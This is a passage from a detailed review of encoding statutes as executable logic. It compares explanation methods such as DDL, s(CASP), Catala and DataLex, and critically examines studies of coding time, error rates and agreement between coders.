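The licence rule δ and the employee rule ε both outrank the general prohibition γ, but the ban ζ outranks ε. An employee's reliance on the employer's licence is therefore not a stable explanation of the permission, because insolvency would end the permission.

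They describe a person's own licence as a stable explanation, but the printed rules do not support this. Suppose a licence holder has an unpaid debt. Then θ makes the person insolvent, η makes a ban obligatory, and ζ prohibits credit activity. The printed ranking places δ above γ but not above ζ, so the program can no longer prove the permission, as in the example of the sign without a superiority statement. *Stable Normative Explanations: From Argumentation to Deontic Logic* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler encoding of the same law that ranks the ban above the licence. In that encoding, the licence is not a stable explanation of the permission, and insolvency is a stable explanation of the prohibition.

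Di Florio and colleagues also treat chains of rules as arguments that can attack one another, and define an explanation as a minimal set of arguments that is enough to make the conclusion acceptable. When a licence holder becomes insolvent, the set contains the fact of insolvency and the argument from insolvency to the prohibition. It omits the licence, because the argument from the licence is too weak to attack the prohibition. The person would probably ask about the licence, so a minimal explanation can leave out the argument that its recipient needs to see defeated.

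Checking stability is also computationally hard. A DDL reasoner works out the consequences of fixed facts quickly, but Di Florio and colleagues state that deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A single set of added facts can show that an explanation is unstable, so proving it stable requires ruling out every such set. If twenty further facts could each be true, false or unstated, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Solvers can avoid trying them one by one, and many legal questions depend on fewer open facts, so the result does not rule out practical use.

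### Justifying the absence of a fact

Prolog answers "not p" when its search for a proof of p fails, and an ordinary Prolog program keeps no reasons for the failure. s(CASP), its relative, turns each failure into something it can prove. From every rule that a coder writes, it derives further rules for when the conclusion does not hold. In simplified form, the traffic rule gives:

```
forbidden :- at_light, not sign.          (written by the coder)

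not forbidden :- not at_light.            (derived)
not forbidden :- at_light, sign.          (derived)
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The program prints its answer as a justification tree, an indented list with each statement above its reasons. A coder can attach English phrases to the terms, and the trees for a driver without a sign and for one with a sign then look roughly like this:

```
the turn is forbidden, because
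    the driver is at a traffic light, and
    there is no evidence that a sign permits the turn

there is no evidence that the turn is forbidden, because
    the driver is at a traffic light, and
    a sign permits the turn
```

The phrase "there is no evidence that" is useful in law because it marks each point where the program relied on a fact being missing, so the driver can see which facts to supply. Ordinary proof listings often leave these points out because no rule or fact corresponds to them.

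The coder has written the exception into the rule, so s(CASP) needs no superiority statement here. Separate rules can still conflict. In an example from the 2012 paper on permissions, one rule prohibits vehicles from entering a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule outranks the other. DDL proves neither duty, so an ambulance driver may enter or stay out. s(CASP) works with stable models, which are sets of conclusions that the rules jointly support. If a coder writes each duty as holding unless the other does, there are two stable models, one in which entry is prohibited and one in which it is compulsory. s(CASP) justifies each duty by the absence of the other.

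*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) shows that this difference is general by proving that three standard ways of reasoning with exceptions cannot capture weak permission when duties conflict. Two correct programs could therefore give the ambulance driver different advice from the same two rules, each with a valid justification. Either program's explanation would be incomplete without a description of how its logic treats unresolved conflicts.

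### Rules and answers in restricted English

Logical English tries to make the rules and the answers readable at once. Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues describe it in a paper within *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). A coder writes in a restricted form of English, and software translates the rules into Prolog, runs them, and translates the answers and explanations back into the same English. The traffic rule would be:

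```
a U-turn is prohibited
    if a driver makes the U-turn at a traffic light
    and it is not the case that
        a sign permits the U-turn.
```

The wording is strict. "A" introduces a new person or thing, "the" refers back to it, and indentation shows which conditions belong together. Coders avoid pronouns, which are often ambiguous. For example, in a rule that prohibits "meetings with unvaccinated people … unless they are excused", "they" could refer to the meetings or the people. Ken Satoh, who developed a legal reasoning system based on Prolog, has argued that lawyers find exceptions hard to follow when coders write them as negated conditions like the one above.

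An explanation can be true and easy to read without revealing that information is missing. Under Italian law, a person born in Italy is a citizen if both parents are unknown or stateless, or if the child does not acquire the parents' citizenship under the law of their state. Kowalski and colleagues encoded this with a condition that must hold "for all cases in which" somebody is a parent of the child. They point out that if a user records a birth in Italy but enters nothing about the parents, the condition holds trivially because no recorded parent fails it, and the program grants citizenship. The explanation that every parent met the condition would not show an official that nobody had entered the parents.

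### The statute beside the code

Catala's coders place the code for each paragraph of a statute directly after that paragraph, so a reader can compare the two paragraph by paragraph. The main example in the 2021 paper is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. Subsection (a) sets the general rule, and paragraph (b)(1) limits the tax-free amount to $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file jointly, and paragraph (b)(3) cancels the benefit if the taxpayer already used it for another sale in the preceding two years.

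A programmer would normally rewrite this as one nested condition that tests the special cases first, which would scatter each paragraph's content across the program. *Catala* instead builds on prioritized default logic, in which a rule has the form

```
a : b₁, …, bₙ / c
```

and allows the conclusion c if a holds and each b is consistent with what is known. A ranking settles which rule prevails when several apply. The coder can thus write the $250,000 limit under (b)(1) and the $500,000 limit under (b)(2)(A) as an exception to it, without changing the earlier code. Someone who asks why the higher limit applied will find its three conditions under the paragraph that contains them. If two rules set different amounts and neither is an exception to the other, Catala stops with an error. In the same position, DDL proves neither conclusion, and a user who saw only the result might not notice the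 conflict.

The language's designers worked with lawyers on the keywords and ran user studies. They intended the language for texts that leave little room for judgement, such as tax and benefit rules. The program's inputs are facts that have already been classified. In section 121, one input is the list of periods in which the taxpayer used the property as a principal residence. If the tax authority believed that the taxpayer lived elsewhere, the dispute would be about this list, which the code treats as given.

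A reader who compares text and code line by line can see which reading of the statute the coder adopted, but may miss that there was an alternative. Kowalski and colleagues noticed an ambiguity in subsection (a), which requires that the taxpayer has "owned and used" the property as a principal residence for periods totalling two years within the last five. Suppose a tenant lives in a house for two years, then buys it, moves out the same day, and sells it two years later. The tenant qualifies if the periods of ownership and use can be counted separately, but has no qualifying time if they must coincide. Catala's code and the Logical English version both count them separately, but Kowalski and colleagues observe that the Catala paper does not mention the ambiguity.

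DataLex, from the Australasian Legal Information Institute, a free online publisher of law, combines closeness to the text with a dialogue. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, describe it alongside a list of seven features that they want from any explainable encoding:

- Anyone can obtain the software that runs the rules, preferably as open source.
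- The language of the rules resembles ordinary English, so that legal advisers can write and maintain them.
- Coded rules correspond as closely as possible to the provisions they represent.
- The encodings are public and reusable.
- A running program can explain its questions, reasoning and conclusions, ideally from the rules themselves and not from separate texts.
- These explanations link to the legal sources.
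- An authority that publishes an encoding answers for its accuracy.

DataLex builds its questions and explanations from the wording of the rules, so coders don't need to write help texts that could become outdated when somebody amends the rules. As in the British nationality program, the user can ask "why" about a question and "how" about a conclusion. The user can also withdraw an earlier answer, or select "What if?" to see where a different answer would lead. For a driver without a sign, "What if?" would show that having a sign changes the result. At the end, the program writes a report that connects the conclusion to the user's answers.

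The program asks the user whether a legal term fits the facts and provides links to legislation and cases to help. Mowbray and colleagues deliberately leave the interpretation of terms out of the encoding. They report that DataLex has every feature on their own list except accountability, which they regard as a matter for governments. They assessed the software's design and did not test whether its users reach better-founded answers.

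With a companion format, ylegis, drafters would write provisions using fixed connecting words such as "and:" and "or:", and a program would convert them into rules. The text would be both law and code, so nobody would have to translate it by hand or explain the translation. Drafters would make the choices that coders now make, and courts would still have to decide what the words mean.

### Explanations built from records

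Huynh and colleagues' method also works when an opaque model made the decision. First, experts specify the minimum content, the audience and an example sentence for each explanation. Engineers then build the software, and finally the people responsible for the application check whether the explanations suit their audience.

The engineers begin with provenance, a record of the people, data and activities that contributed to a decision. They use a World Wide Web Consortium standard that distinguishes entities, such as a credit report, from activities, such as calculating a score, and from agents, the people or organisations responsible. Whenever the application makes a decision, it logs the data needed to fill in these records. A query then traces the decision back to the items that influenced it, and an explanation plan, a grammatical template with gaps, turns those items into a sentence.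 In one example, an applicant reads that their credit score "was impacted by" their salary and a late payment, with a reference to each record. The same plan can produce a sentence for bank staff by changing "your" to "the borrower's".

This method can show where a fact came from, which rule-based traces usually don't. An applicant who learns that a particular data provider reported a late payment can dispute that record. In the traffic lights example, the equivalent would be a note of who reported the sign and when. But the explanation includes only as much of the decision's logic as the log does. Another model sentence, written to meet a data protection requirement, states that an automated scoring system considered the applicant's application and a credit score, but not why the score led to a refusal.

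Huynh and colleagues estimate that the engineering took 3.2 person-days for the twelve sentences of the school allocation case, or about two hours a sentence. The credit card case took 29.6 days for 34 sentences, or about 6.5 hours each, partly because the team was still building the underlying software. The lower figure is the better guide to how long the engineering would take with finished tools, but it leaves out much of the work, including the experts' analysis and the connection to a live system. Three of the researchers did the engineering, using simulated decisions. The team estimated the hours from the dates of the first and last changes to the files and the share of working time each engineer gave to the project.

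They reviewed the history of those files and found thirteen occasions on which they had to revise earlier work. In some cases, the application's records lacked a detail the engineers needed for a sentence. An organisation that decides what to explain only after a complaint may find that it never stored the necessary data.

The approaches cover different parts of a legal decision:

| Approach | Coding step | Classification step | Inference step |
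|---|---|---|---|
| DDL proof trace | Displays the chosen rules and rankings | Lists the facts as given | Full derivation, including why a conclusion failed |
| Stable explanation | Displays the rules it uses | Separates facts that secure the result from facts that leave it open | A selected part of the derivation |
| s(CASP) | Displays the chosen rules | Marks where a missing fact mattered | Full derivation, including negative conditions |
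| Logical English | Displays the reading in restricted English | Lists the facts as given | Derivation in the same English |
| Catala | Places each paragraph beside its code | Takes classified facts as input | A reader can follow the calculation paragraph by paragraph |
| DataLex | Stays close to the text and links to it | Leaves the judgement to the user, with links to cases | "Why?", "How?", "What if?" and a final report |
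| Provenance records | Nothing, unless the log covers it | Identifies the source of each item of data | Shows which data influenced the result |

### The reasons behind the rules

None of the entries for the coding step includes the reasons for a rule. The classic criticism of this omission concerns MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice, and William Clancey examined these explanations in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981). One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes an essay he wrote in April 1975 asking why such a simple rule was so difficult to understand.

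The rule against giving tetracycline to young children links age directly to the advice and omits the reasons. Tetracycline settles in growing teeth and can stain them permanently, and people regard stained teeth as a harm worth avoiding. The first reason is causal and the second is social, and a program that repeats the rule gives neither. Someone who knows the reasons, unlike a student who has learned only the rule, can also recognise an exception, such as a child with a deadly infection that no other available drug will treat.

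The objection also applies to an encoded statute, because a trace that cites `ban` explains neither why the legislature prohibited U-turns at traffic lights nor why the coder represented the provision in this way. Leaving out the legislature's reasons is less serious than leaving out the medical reasons was in MYCIN. Doctors should follow the tetracycline rule only because the facts about teeth support it, but officials must follow a statute because a legislature enacted it, whether or not they agree with its purpose. Correctly citing a clear rule therefore does justify a decision. Mowbray and colleagues similarly require explanations to be legally sound and based on permissible sources, not merely convincing. Purpose becomes important again when the wording is unclear, because courts often consult it to decide what the words cover.

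Supporters of encoding can reply that a system could also store the missing reasons. Links like those in DataLex lead from a rule to the provision and to cases about it. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) proposes a more formal method, in which an explanation contains the norms used in the accepted argument and in an argument that defends it, the principles most directly behind those norms, and the order of priority among the principles. In the traffic light example, a coder might attach road safety to the ban and local traffic management to the sign, and rank local management higher at junctions where the authority has put up a sign. The driver would then receive a reason for the ranking as well as the ranking.

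Somebody still has to enter those principles, which statutes often leave unstated. A false or doubtful principle would look just as authoritative in the output as a sound one. In the 1970s, Clancey writes, his group thought of such notes as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he regarded them as design rationales, which help later readers understand why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, but don't prove that the rule is correct.

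This more modest aim suits legal coding, where a coder usually can't prove that a reading is correct. Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, argues that an encoding should be treated as one interpretation of the law, not as its correct meaning. On that view, a useful explanation of the coding step would record who chose the reading, on what authority, and which alternatives they rejected. For section 121(a), two sentences would be enough to say that the coders count the periods of ownership and use separately and that another reading requires the periods to overlap. A tax official who preferred the overlapping reading would then know which line of the encoding to challenge.

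## How long does legal coding take, and how many errors do coders make?

Recording the reasons for each reading would add to work that is already slow. The most detailed measurement comes from the Italian experiment that produced the knives and homicide encodings. Cristani and colleagues timed fourteen people as they encoded seven short legal texts, then tested the results on scenarios. They report that coding takes about two hours a page and call it "a reliable process". Other projects have reported similar speeds, but the researchers based their claim about reliability on errors they counted only after several rounds of correction.

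### The texts and the coders

Three expert jurists assembled eleven texts from the Italian penal and private codes, together with the legal documents each text refers to. The researchers picked seven that varied in length and "depth", a score for how far a text is from the constitution.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 673 | 891 | 1,287 | 1,455 | 1,822 | 2,011 | 2,344 |
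| Depth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The seven texts total 10,483 characters. Cristani and colleagues take 1,800 characters as an average page, which makes the total just under six pages. The longest text is about a page and a third.

Their paper defines depth in two ways. The first counts the steps in a chain of references: the constitution and the norms that implement it have depth 1, a text that depends only on these has depth 2, and so on. The second goes by type of document: 0 for treaties, 1 for constitutional norms, 2 for the fundamental codes, 3 for general laws, 4 for decrees and regulations, and 5 for technical annexes. The two definitions can give different scores, because an article in a code may refer to a decree. All seven texts came from codes, which have depth 2 under the second definition, but the jurists gave five of them a depth of 3 or 4, probably because they were following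 references.

The researchers recruited thirty people, 23 jurists and seven others, and taught them the basics of DDL at a workshop. Each recruit then encoded a trial text, and those who did so correctly went on to encode a trial scenario. Fourteen people passed both tests. They read the seven texts and rated their own expertise on each, from 0 to 1. Eight gave ratings between 0.5 and 1.0 that varied from text to text. The other six each gave the same rating for every text, between 0.1 and 0.3.

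The published table of ratings does not identify the jurists. If the six low raters were the non-jurists, then six of the seven non-jurists passed but only eight of the 23 jurists did. That would mean the selection favoured people comfortable with formal rules over people who knew the law. It would also fit the researchers' remark that they included some non-jurists for their expertise in coding.

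Each of the fourteen coders encoded all seven texts alone. Jurists and non-jurists then exchanged encodings, listened to corrections and revised their work. The researchers added a roughly standard estimate of the time for this exchange to each coder's total. The totals exclude the time jurists spent collecting the related documents, and probably also the time coders spent first reading the texts.

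### Two hours a page

The coders took an average of 3.99 seconds per character (median 4.06, standard deviation 0.94), with timings ranging from 1.8 to 5.91 seconds. For a page of 1,800 characters, the average comes to about two hours and the fastest timing to 54 minutes. Both published versions give the slowest as 3 hours 57 minutes a page, but 5.91 seconds times 1,800 characters is 2 hours 57 minutes.

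Cristani and colleagues argue that the average is a good predictor because the timings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). But how well an average predicts a single case depends on how widely the cases vary. The standard deviation here is almost a quarter of the average, so if the timings are normally distributed, about a third of them would fall outside the range from one and a half to two and a half hours a page. The evidence that they are normally distributed is also unclear. Using the Shapiro-Wilk test, they report a departure from normality "below 0.01" against a threshold of 0.05. If that figure is the test's p-value, the test rejects the normal distribution.

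In the May abstract, Cristani and colleagues present a technique for forecasting coding time from legal knowledge, knowledge of coding, length and depth, which they call a model in the September abstract. But in the conclusions of both versions, they say they have no technique for predicting how long a single piece of law will take. Neither version gives a formula that combines the four factors. In practice, they forecast the time by multiplying the length of a text by four seconds.

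Estimating coding time from length can still work for a large body of law, where slow and fast passages offset each other. Differences between coders offset each other only if many people share the work, since a slow coder is likely to be slow throughout. The September version proposes that coding time grows in proportion to length, with few exceptions, but says this needs more evidence. The experiment included no text longer than a page and a third. In a long statute, later provisions can require changes to rules coded earlier, as happened when the British Nationality Act was coded.

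The encodings were on average 19% longer than the texts, measured in characters, with a standard deviation of 9% and a range from 2% to 33%. Without the two extremes, the average is 20% and the standard deviation 3%. These figures probably describe seven averages, one for each text, rather than the 98 individual encodings, because removing two of 98 values could hardly reduce the spread that much. Cristani and colleagues consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. The number of characters also depends heavily on naming, since a coder who preferred shorter names than `Mario_buys_Arsenic` would produce a shorter encoding with the same rules.

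### Expertise and depth

Time per character had a correlation of −0.287 with self-rated expertise, and almost exactly the same correlation with the depth of the text. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so each factor accounts for about 8% of the variation in speed. Even if their effects did not overlap, more than four fifths of the variation would remain unexplained. Cristani and colleagues conclude that differences in speed depend more on the coder's expertise than on the depth of the text, but the two correlations don't support that ranking.

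The evidence for both is weaker than it looks, since the 98 timings come from fourteen people who each coded the same seven texts and are therefore not independent. The expertise ratings mostly separate eight people who rated themselves fairly high from six who rated themselves very low, so any other difference between the groups, such as experience with formal languages, would also affect the correlation. Depth varies only across the seven texts, and only one of them has depth 4.

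The depth result also contradicts the explanation that Cristani and colleagues give. They attribute it to the greater difficulty of deeper texts, which should have made coding slower, but the negative correlation means that coders spent less time per character on those texts. This may be because the deeper texts in this sample also tended to be longer, with a correlation of about 0.48 between the two rows of the table. If starting any text takes a fixed amount of time, for example to choose the vocabulary, the time per character will fall as texts get longer. That would explain the negative correlation, but it would also count against the proposal that time is proportional to length.

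Coding got faster as self-rated expertise rose to 0.8 and slower above that. Cristani and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise overrated themselves and true experts underrated themselves. This could be right, but they had no independent measure of expertise to check it against. The mix of texts may also have contributed to the slowness at the top of the scale, because coders were generally slower on shallow texts. Only 19 of the 98 ratings were 0.9 or higher, and six of those were for text 4, one of the two shallowest texts.

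### What the 6 per cent counts

To test the encodings, the jurists chose six scenarios from a pool of seventeen and worked out the legal consequences of each. The fourteen coders then translated the scenarios into facts and rules. The researchers assigned this work at random, but made sure nobody coded a scenario for their own encoding. Translating the scenarios took as long per character as encoding the law. The researchers had expected it to take almost no time, and they had to change the experiment to measure it.

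Five technical specialists then ran everything in Houdini and corrected small mistakes in the files. This added about 20% to the total coding time, although the researchers call the time irrelevant. The error rate, based on the number of wrongly coded scenarios for each encoding, averaged 6%. The coders corrected most of these errors almost immediately, and the recoding took 5.8% of the original coding time.

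Cristani and colleagues do not give the counts behind the 6% error rate. If each of the fourteen people coded all six scenarios, there were 84 coded scenarios and about five were wrong. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 13%, even if the errors were independent.

Several things reduced the errors before the researchers counted them. The researchers had excluded the sixteen recruits who failed a trial, the coders had corrected one another's encodings, and the specialists had repaired the files. The people who coded the scenarios had also encoded the same seven texts themselves and could read the encoding they were working with, so they could match its vocabulary. Cristani and colleagues acknowledge this last point and expect that the error rate would be higher if different people coded the law and the scenarios.

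The error rate after review is a reasonable measure for projects that also select their coders and review their work. But it does not show how often a trained person makes a mistake when encoding a provision, or how often the finished encodings misstate the law. Six scenarios can test only some of the rules in seven texts, and the expected outcomes came from the jurists' own reading. Cristani and colleagues do not explain which reading counted as correct in the homicide case, on which the experimenters disagreed. They also present the printed homicide encoding as giving the right result, despite its extra penalty.

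Measured accuracy can be lower when encoded rules are checked against outside records. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, encoded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized and compared the results with the status that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. The results matched 83% to 86% of the disclosures. After Bae added a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, agreement rose to 89% to 90%. The remaining disagreements are not all coding errors, since companies can misreport their status, and figures for a different law in a different country cannot be used as an error rate for the Italian texts. Still, the improvement shows how much a provision outside the main text can matter. Test scenarios written by people who had overlooked the same provision would not have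 revealed its absence.

Correcting errors may also take longer than it did in Italy. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes a small study in which two groups, including lawyers and ethicists, had 25 minutes to remove conflicts and redundancies from a set of rules. They fixed only half of these problems with the existing software but all of them with help from a language model, and the average time per fix fell by 63%. Two groups are too few to estimate the improvement reliably. The study also tested faults that software can detect, and software usually can't detect a misreading of the law.

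The experiment also did not test explanations. Cristani and colleagues regard an encoding as an explanation of its text, but they measured time, length and scenario errors. They came closest to testing readability when they asked coders to write scenarios for somebody else's encoding. Those coders had training in DDL and had already encoded the same text, so their success is weak evidence that a claimant or a judge could learn anything from the rules.

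### An estimate for the Italian criminal code

Cristani and colleagues use their average of four seconds per character to estimate the time needed to encode the whole Italian criminal code, which has 832 articles and 435,939 characters, or about 242 pages. Encoding the rules alone would take 485 hours. They add another 485 hours for finding suitable cases to use as scenarios, a larger amount for encoding those cases, and 20% of all the coding time for testing. The total is 2,813 hours, which they convert to about 23 person-months.

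They multiply by three for the scenarios, which does not match their description. They report that experts at the workshop estimated the scenarios would be at least twice as long as the code. They may have counted the extra 100% for finding cases a second time. Their total also omits the 5.8% for correcting errors that they measured in the experiment. The second column below changes both.

| Stage | Published estimate (hours) | Scenarios at twice the length, with corrections (hours) |
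|---|---|---|
| Encode the rules | 485 | 485 |
| Find scenarios | 485 | 485 |
| Encode the scenarios | 1,455 | 970 |
| Test | 388 | 291 |
| Correct errors | not included | 84 |
| Total | 2,813 | 2,315 |

Neither total is precise. Only the coding speed, the testing overhead and the correction time come from the experiment, while the hours for finding cases and the length of the scenarios are guesses. The totals also depend heavily on the coder's speed. One person working at the fastest recorded speed would need 218 hours for the rules, and one working at the slowest would need 716.

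The code may also take longer per character than the sample did, because Cristani and colleagues give its typical depth as 1 or 2, and shallower texts were slower in their experiment.

The researchers name several sources of extra work that they could not estimate. Coders would have to resolve discrepancies between their encodings, which they expect to take very long. Real case reports are rarely as tidy as their scenarios, and some involve several crimes or several defendants. The code also depends on the constitution and the code of criminal procedure. Their list omits other work, such as training the coders, encoding the case law that determines what the articles mean, and updating the rules whenever parliament amends the code.

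They also calculate that 26 people could finish in about one month if each took one of the code's 26 titles, though they doubt the work could be divided so neatly. The project would also have to train about 56 people to find 26 coders, if recruits passed the trials at the same rate as in the experiment.

### Other measurements of effort

The figure of two hours a page has some outside support, though less than the citations suggest. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report anecdotal evidence from large projects that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, with serious concerns about burnout. They cite the Italian experiment as confirming the rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeats the anecdote and describes the burnout rate as very high, but contains no timings.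 Governatori is an author of all three papers, so they are not independent of one another.

Two hours a page gives four pages in an eight-hour day, so the numbers match. But the anecdote is about experienced coders, while the experiment's participants had just attended a workshop. Experience may make little difference to speed, or the time for the real projects may include checking, which the experiment counted separately. If the two hours cover only the rules, adding scenarios and testing in the same proportions as the criminal code estimate brings the total to between nine and twelve hours a page, which is less than one page a day.

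Merigoux (2022), one of the designers of Catala, gives a fuller account of encoding France's housing benefits from 106 pages of legislation and regulations. Lawyers and programmers spent 50 hours coding in pairs, and legal research and miscellaneous programming took another 120 hours. The recorded hours come to 1.6 a page if each hour of pair work counts once, and 2.1 if it counts for both people. The team put the whole implementation at one and a half to two person-months. The per-page figures are close to the Italian two hours, but the pages may differ in length, so the match may be partly luck. The split of the work is more informative, because research and miscellaneous programming took more than twice as long as the pair sessions. In the Italian experiment, jurists had already gathered the related documents before timing began.

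The designers of *Catala* had earlier timed their work on section 121, the US tax rule on home sales. In four two-hour sessions, programmers and specialist tax lawyers encoded about 15% of the section. They attributed this relatively slow progress to considering every situation that could arise. At the same speed, the whole section would take about 53 hours of joint sessions. The remainder might go faster, since they had already encoded the section's core and most-used exceptions and expected the rest to be a long tail of special cases. They concluded from these eight hours that a small team could encode the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years. That is a large extrapolation from part of one section, even if a lawyer on the project considered the section among the most difficult in the code.

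Some projects measure coding time per rule instead of per page, because one page may contain a single definition and another a dozen exceptions. In the Australian copyright experiment, Witt and colleagues gave three legally trained coders up to 7.5 hours each to encode four sections. The coders wrote 59, 68 and 70 rules, taking at most six to eight minutes per rule. The next week, they had the same limit for three other sections and wrote between 24 and 43 rules each, taking at most 10 to 19 minutes per rule. These are upper limits because Witt and colleagues did not record how much of the allowed time the coders used.

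*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) gives a similar figure of five to eight minutes per rule for experienced annotators, who break a policy document into its smallest separate requirements. At that speed, a large document takes tens of hours, not counting the time annotators need to settle their disagreements. The paper also reports that a language-model pipeline processed four documents in 30 minutes to three hours each, for about $20 in total. According to Horner and colleagues, an older method that extracted rules with hand-written grammatical patterns needed many iterations and did not significantly reduce the time needed to produce a complete encoding.

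## Do different people encode the same law in the same way?

Two coders who read the same provision usually write different rules, even if they have the same legal training and use the same formal language. Often only the names or the structure differ, but some differences change the outcome of a case. Cristani and colleagues did not measure how similar their coders' encodings were, so the closest measurement comes from the Australian copyright experiment.

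### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The three coders whom Witt and colleagues recruited in late 2020 already worked together on a larger project and followed its naming conventions, so they probably had more in common than coders from different organisations would.

In the first week they encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They worked in separate files and could not talk to one another. They began the second week with a two-hour online meeting, where they wrote one file of agreed atoms. Each then worked alone on three other sections, about what copyright in a work consists of, which works have it and what infringes it. They could read the agreed file but not change it.

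A program then compared the files in pairs. If one coder wrote a items, another wrote b, and s items appeared in both, the similarity is

```
2s / (a + b)
```

which is the number of shared items divided by the average number of items. Witt and colleagues repeated the comparison after cleaning the files by hand. They put atom names into one format, removed words such as "the", changed verbs to the present tense and repaired rules that would not run.

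| Average similarity | Week 1, as written | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2, as written | Week 2, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 16.85% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

Cleaning alone raised the similarity of atoms in the first week from 4% to 40%, so much of the original disagreement was about spelling and grammar. The meeting also seems to have raised similarity, though some of the increase was almost automatic because the coders had just written a common list of terms. More surprisingly, over 40% of the atoms still differed after the meeting.

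Rules agree less than atoms because two rules match only if all their atoms match and the coders have combined them in the same way. If 58% of atoms match and a typical rule contains four, we would expect roughly 11% of rules to match (0.58⁴) even if everyone structured them alike. The actual figure was 1%, from a single rule that the first two coders shared. After cleaning, the percentages imply that the first and third coders, who wrote 43 rules each, shared 23. The second coder wrote only 24 rules and shared 12 with the first and 9 with the third.

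These numbers show that wording varies a lot, but they don't reliably show how much a meeting helps. There were only three coders, and the sections they encoded changed between the two weeks. The later sections may have been easier to encode uniformly, and by then the coders had a week's more practice. The published atom counts for the second week also don't fit the percentages. By this measure, coders with 62 and 26 atoms can't be more than 59% similar, but the cleaned figure for that pair is 86%. The cleaning would have had to merge many of the 62 atoms to reach that figure.

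*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports these results differently. It states that 10% to 30% of rules matched exactly in the second week, but Witt and colleagues' own table gives a maximum of 3% for that week. The ranges suggest that it swapped the cleaned figures for the first week with the uncleaned figures for the second.

### One atom or eight

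Witt and colleagues attribute part of the variation to granularity, meaning how finely a coder splits the statutory text. For section 40, on research or study, they contrast the following atoms, with names shortened here:

```
First coder:   purpose_research_or_study

Third coder:   made_for_study               made_for_research
               made_by_lecturer_study       made_by_lecturer_research
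               made_by_teacher_study        made_by_teacher_research
               made_in_connection_study     made_in_connection_research
```

They prefer the finer version, partly because an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. Since the section covers both, a single atom gives the right result as long as whoever enters the facts understands it to mean either research or study. However, it doesn't record which one applied.

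To reconcile the two versions, Witt and colleagues suggest a rule under which any of the third coder's eight atoms establishes the first coder's single atom. Judging by the atoms' names, this rule would change the law. The third coder's atoms describe who produced a work and for what course, while the first coder's describes why somebody is using it. Under the suggested rule, a company that copied a lecturer's notes to sell them would count as using them for research or study. Witt and colleagues warn that tidying a rule's structure can alter its meaning, and their own example may do this.

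Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example of granularity in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, which describes a later Australian project. They encoded a 2019 Act that requires providers of financial products to specify which consumers each product is for. Section 994P mentions conduct that caused, or is likely to cause, loss or damage to a class of people. A coder can represent this as one atom or as four, by pairing "caused" and "likely to cause" with "loss" and "damage". The choice hardly matters in one short section, but the differences add up over a whole Act.

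The two projects shared two researchers but adopted opposite policies on how finely to split phrases into atoms. Witt and colleagues advise coders to split finely at first, because they can always combine atoms later. Burdon and colleagues kept a phrase whole unless this would make the encoding legally inaccurate, for example if "loss" and "damage" had different legal effects. Either policy would probably make encodings within a team more alike, but encodings from teams with different policies would still be hard to combine.

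### Different structure, different answer

Section 31(1)(c) of the Copyright Act gives the owner of copyright in certain works, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of them commercially. Two of the coders wrote, in simplified form:

```
First coder:
    work & copyright & ~computer_program  =>  rental_right

Second coder:
    rental:     work & copyright    =>  rental_right
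    exception:  computer_program    =>  ~rental_right
    exception >> rental
```

Here `&` means "and" and `~` means "not". Witt and colleagues call both versions technically sound and the first one simpler, but the two versions give different answers when nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program. The first rule then fails because the reasoning program can't prove its third condition. In the second version the exception fails instead, so the owner has the right. A coder faces the same choice about missing facts with the sign at the traffic lights.

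Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two of the three coders wrote these as obligations, so an official who ignored the effect on the market would be violating a duty. The first coder wrote them as plain conclusions, so the program would infer that anyone who decides the question has considered the listed matters, and would conclude that the same official had complied. Only the second coder's printed rules include how substantial the copied part is, which is one of the five matters.

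Burdon and colleagues give an example in which the grouping of a list matters. Section 994F(3) requires certain people to record specified information about the distribution of a financial product. They considered two encodings, shown here with simplified names:

```
One duty:
    item_a & item_b & item_c       =>  information
    information & circumstances    =>  [O] record_information

Separate duties:
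    item_a & circumstances         =>  [O] record_item_a
    item_b & circumstances         =>  [O] record_item_b
    item_c & circumstances         =>  [O] record_item_c
```

They objected to the first version because only the names connect the atom that defines the information with the atom for recording it, and they used separate duties in the final encoding. Separate duties are also preferable because the first version creates no duty unless all the items exist. A firm with items A and B but no item C would not have to record anything. The drawback of separate duties is that the encoding no longer represents the list as one body of information.

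### Speeding tickets from one car

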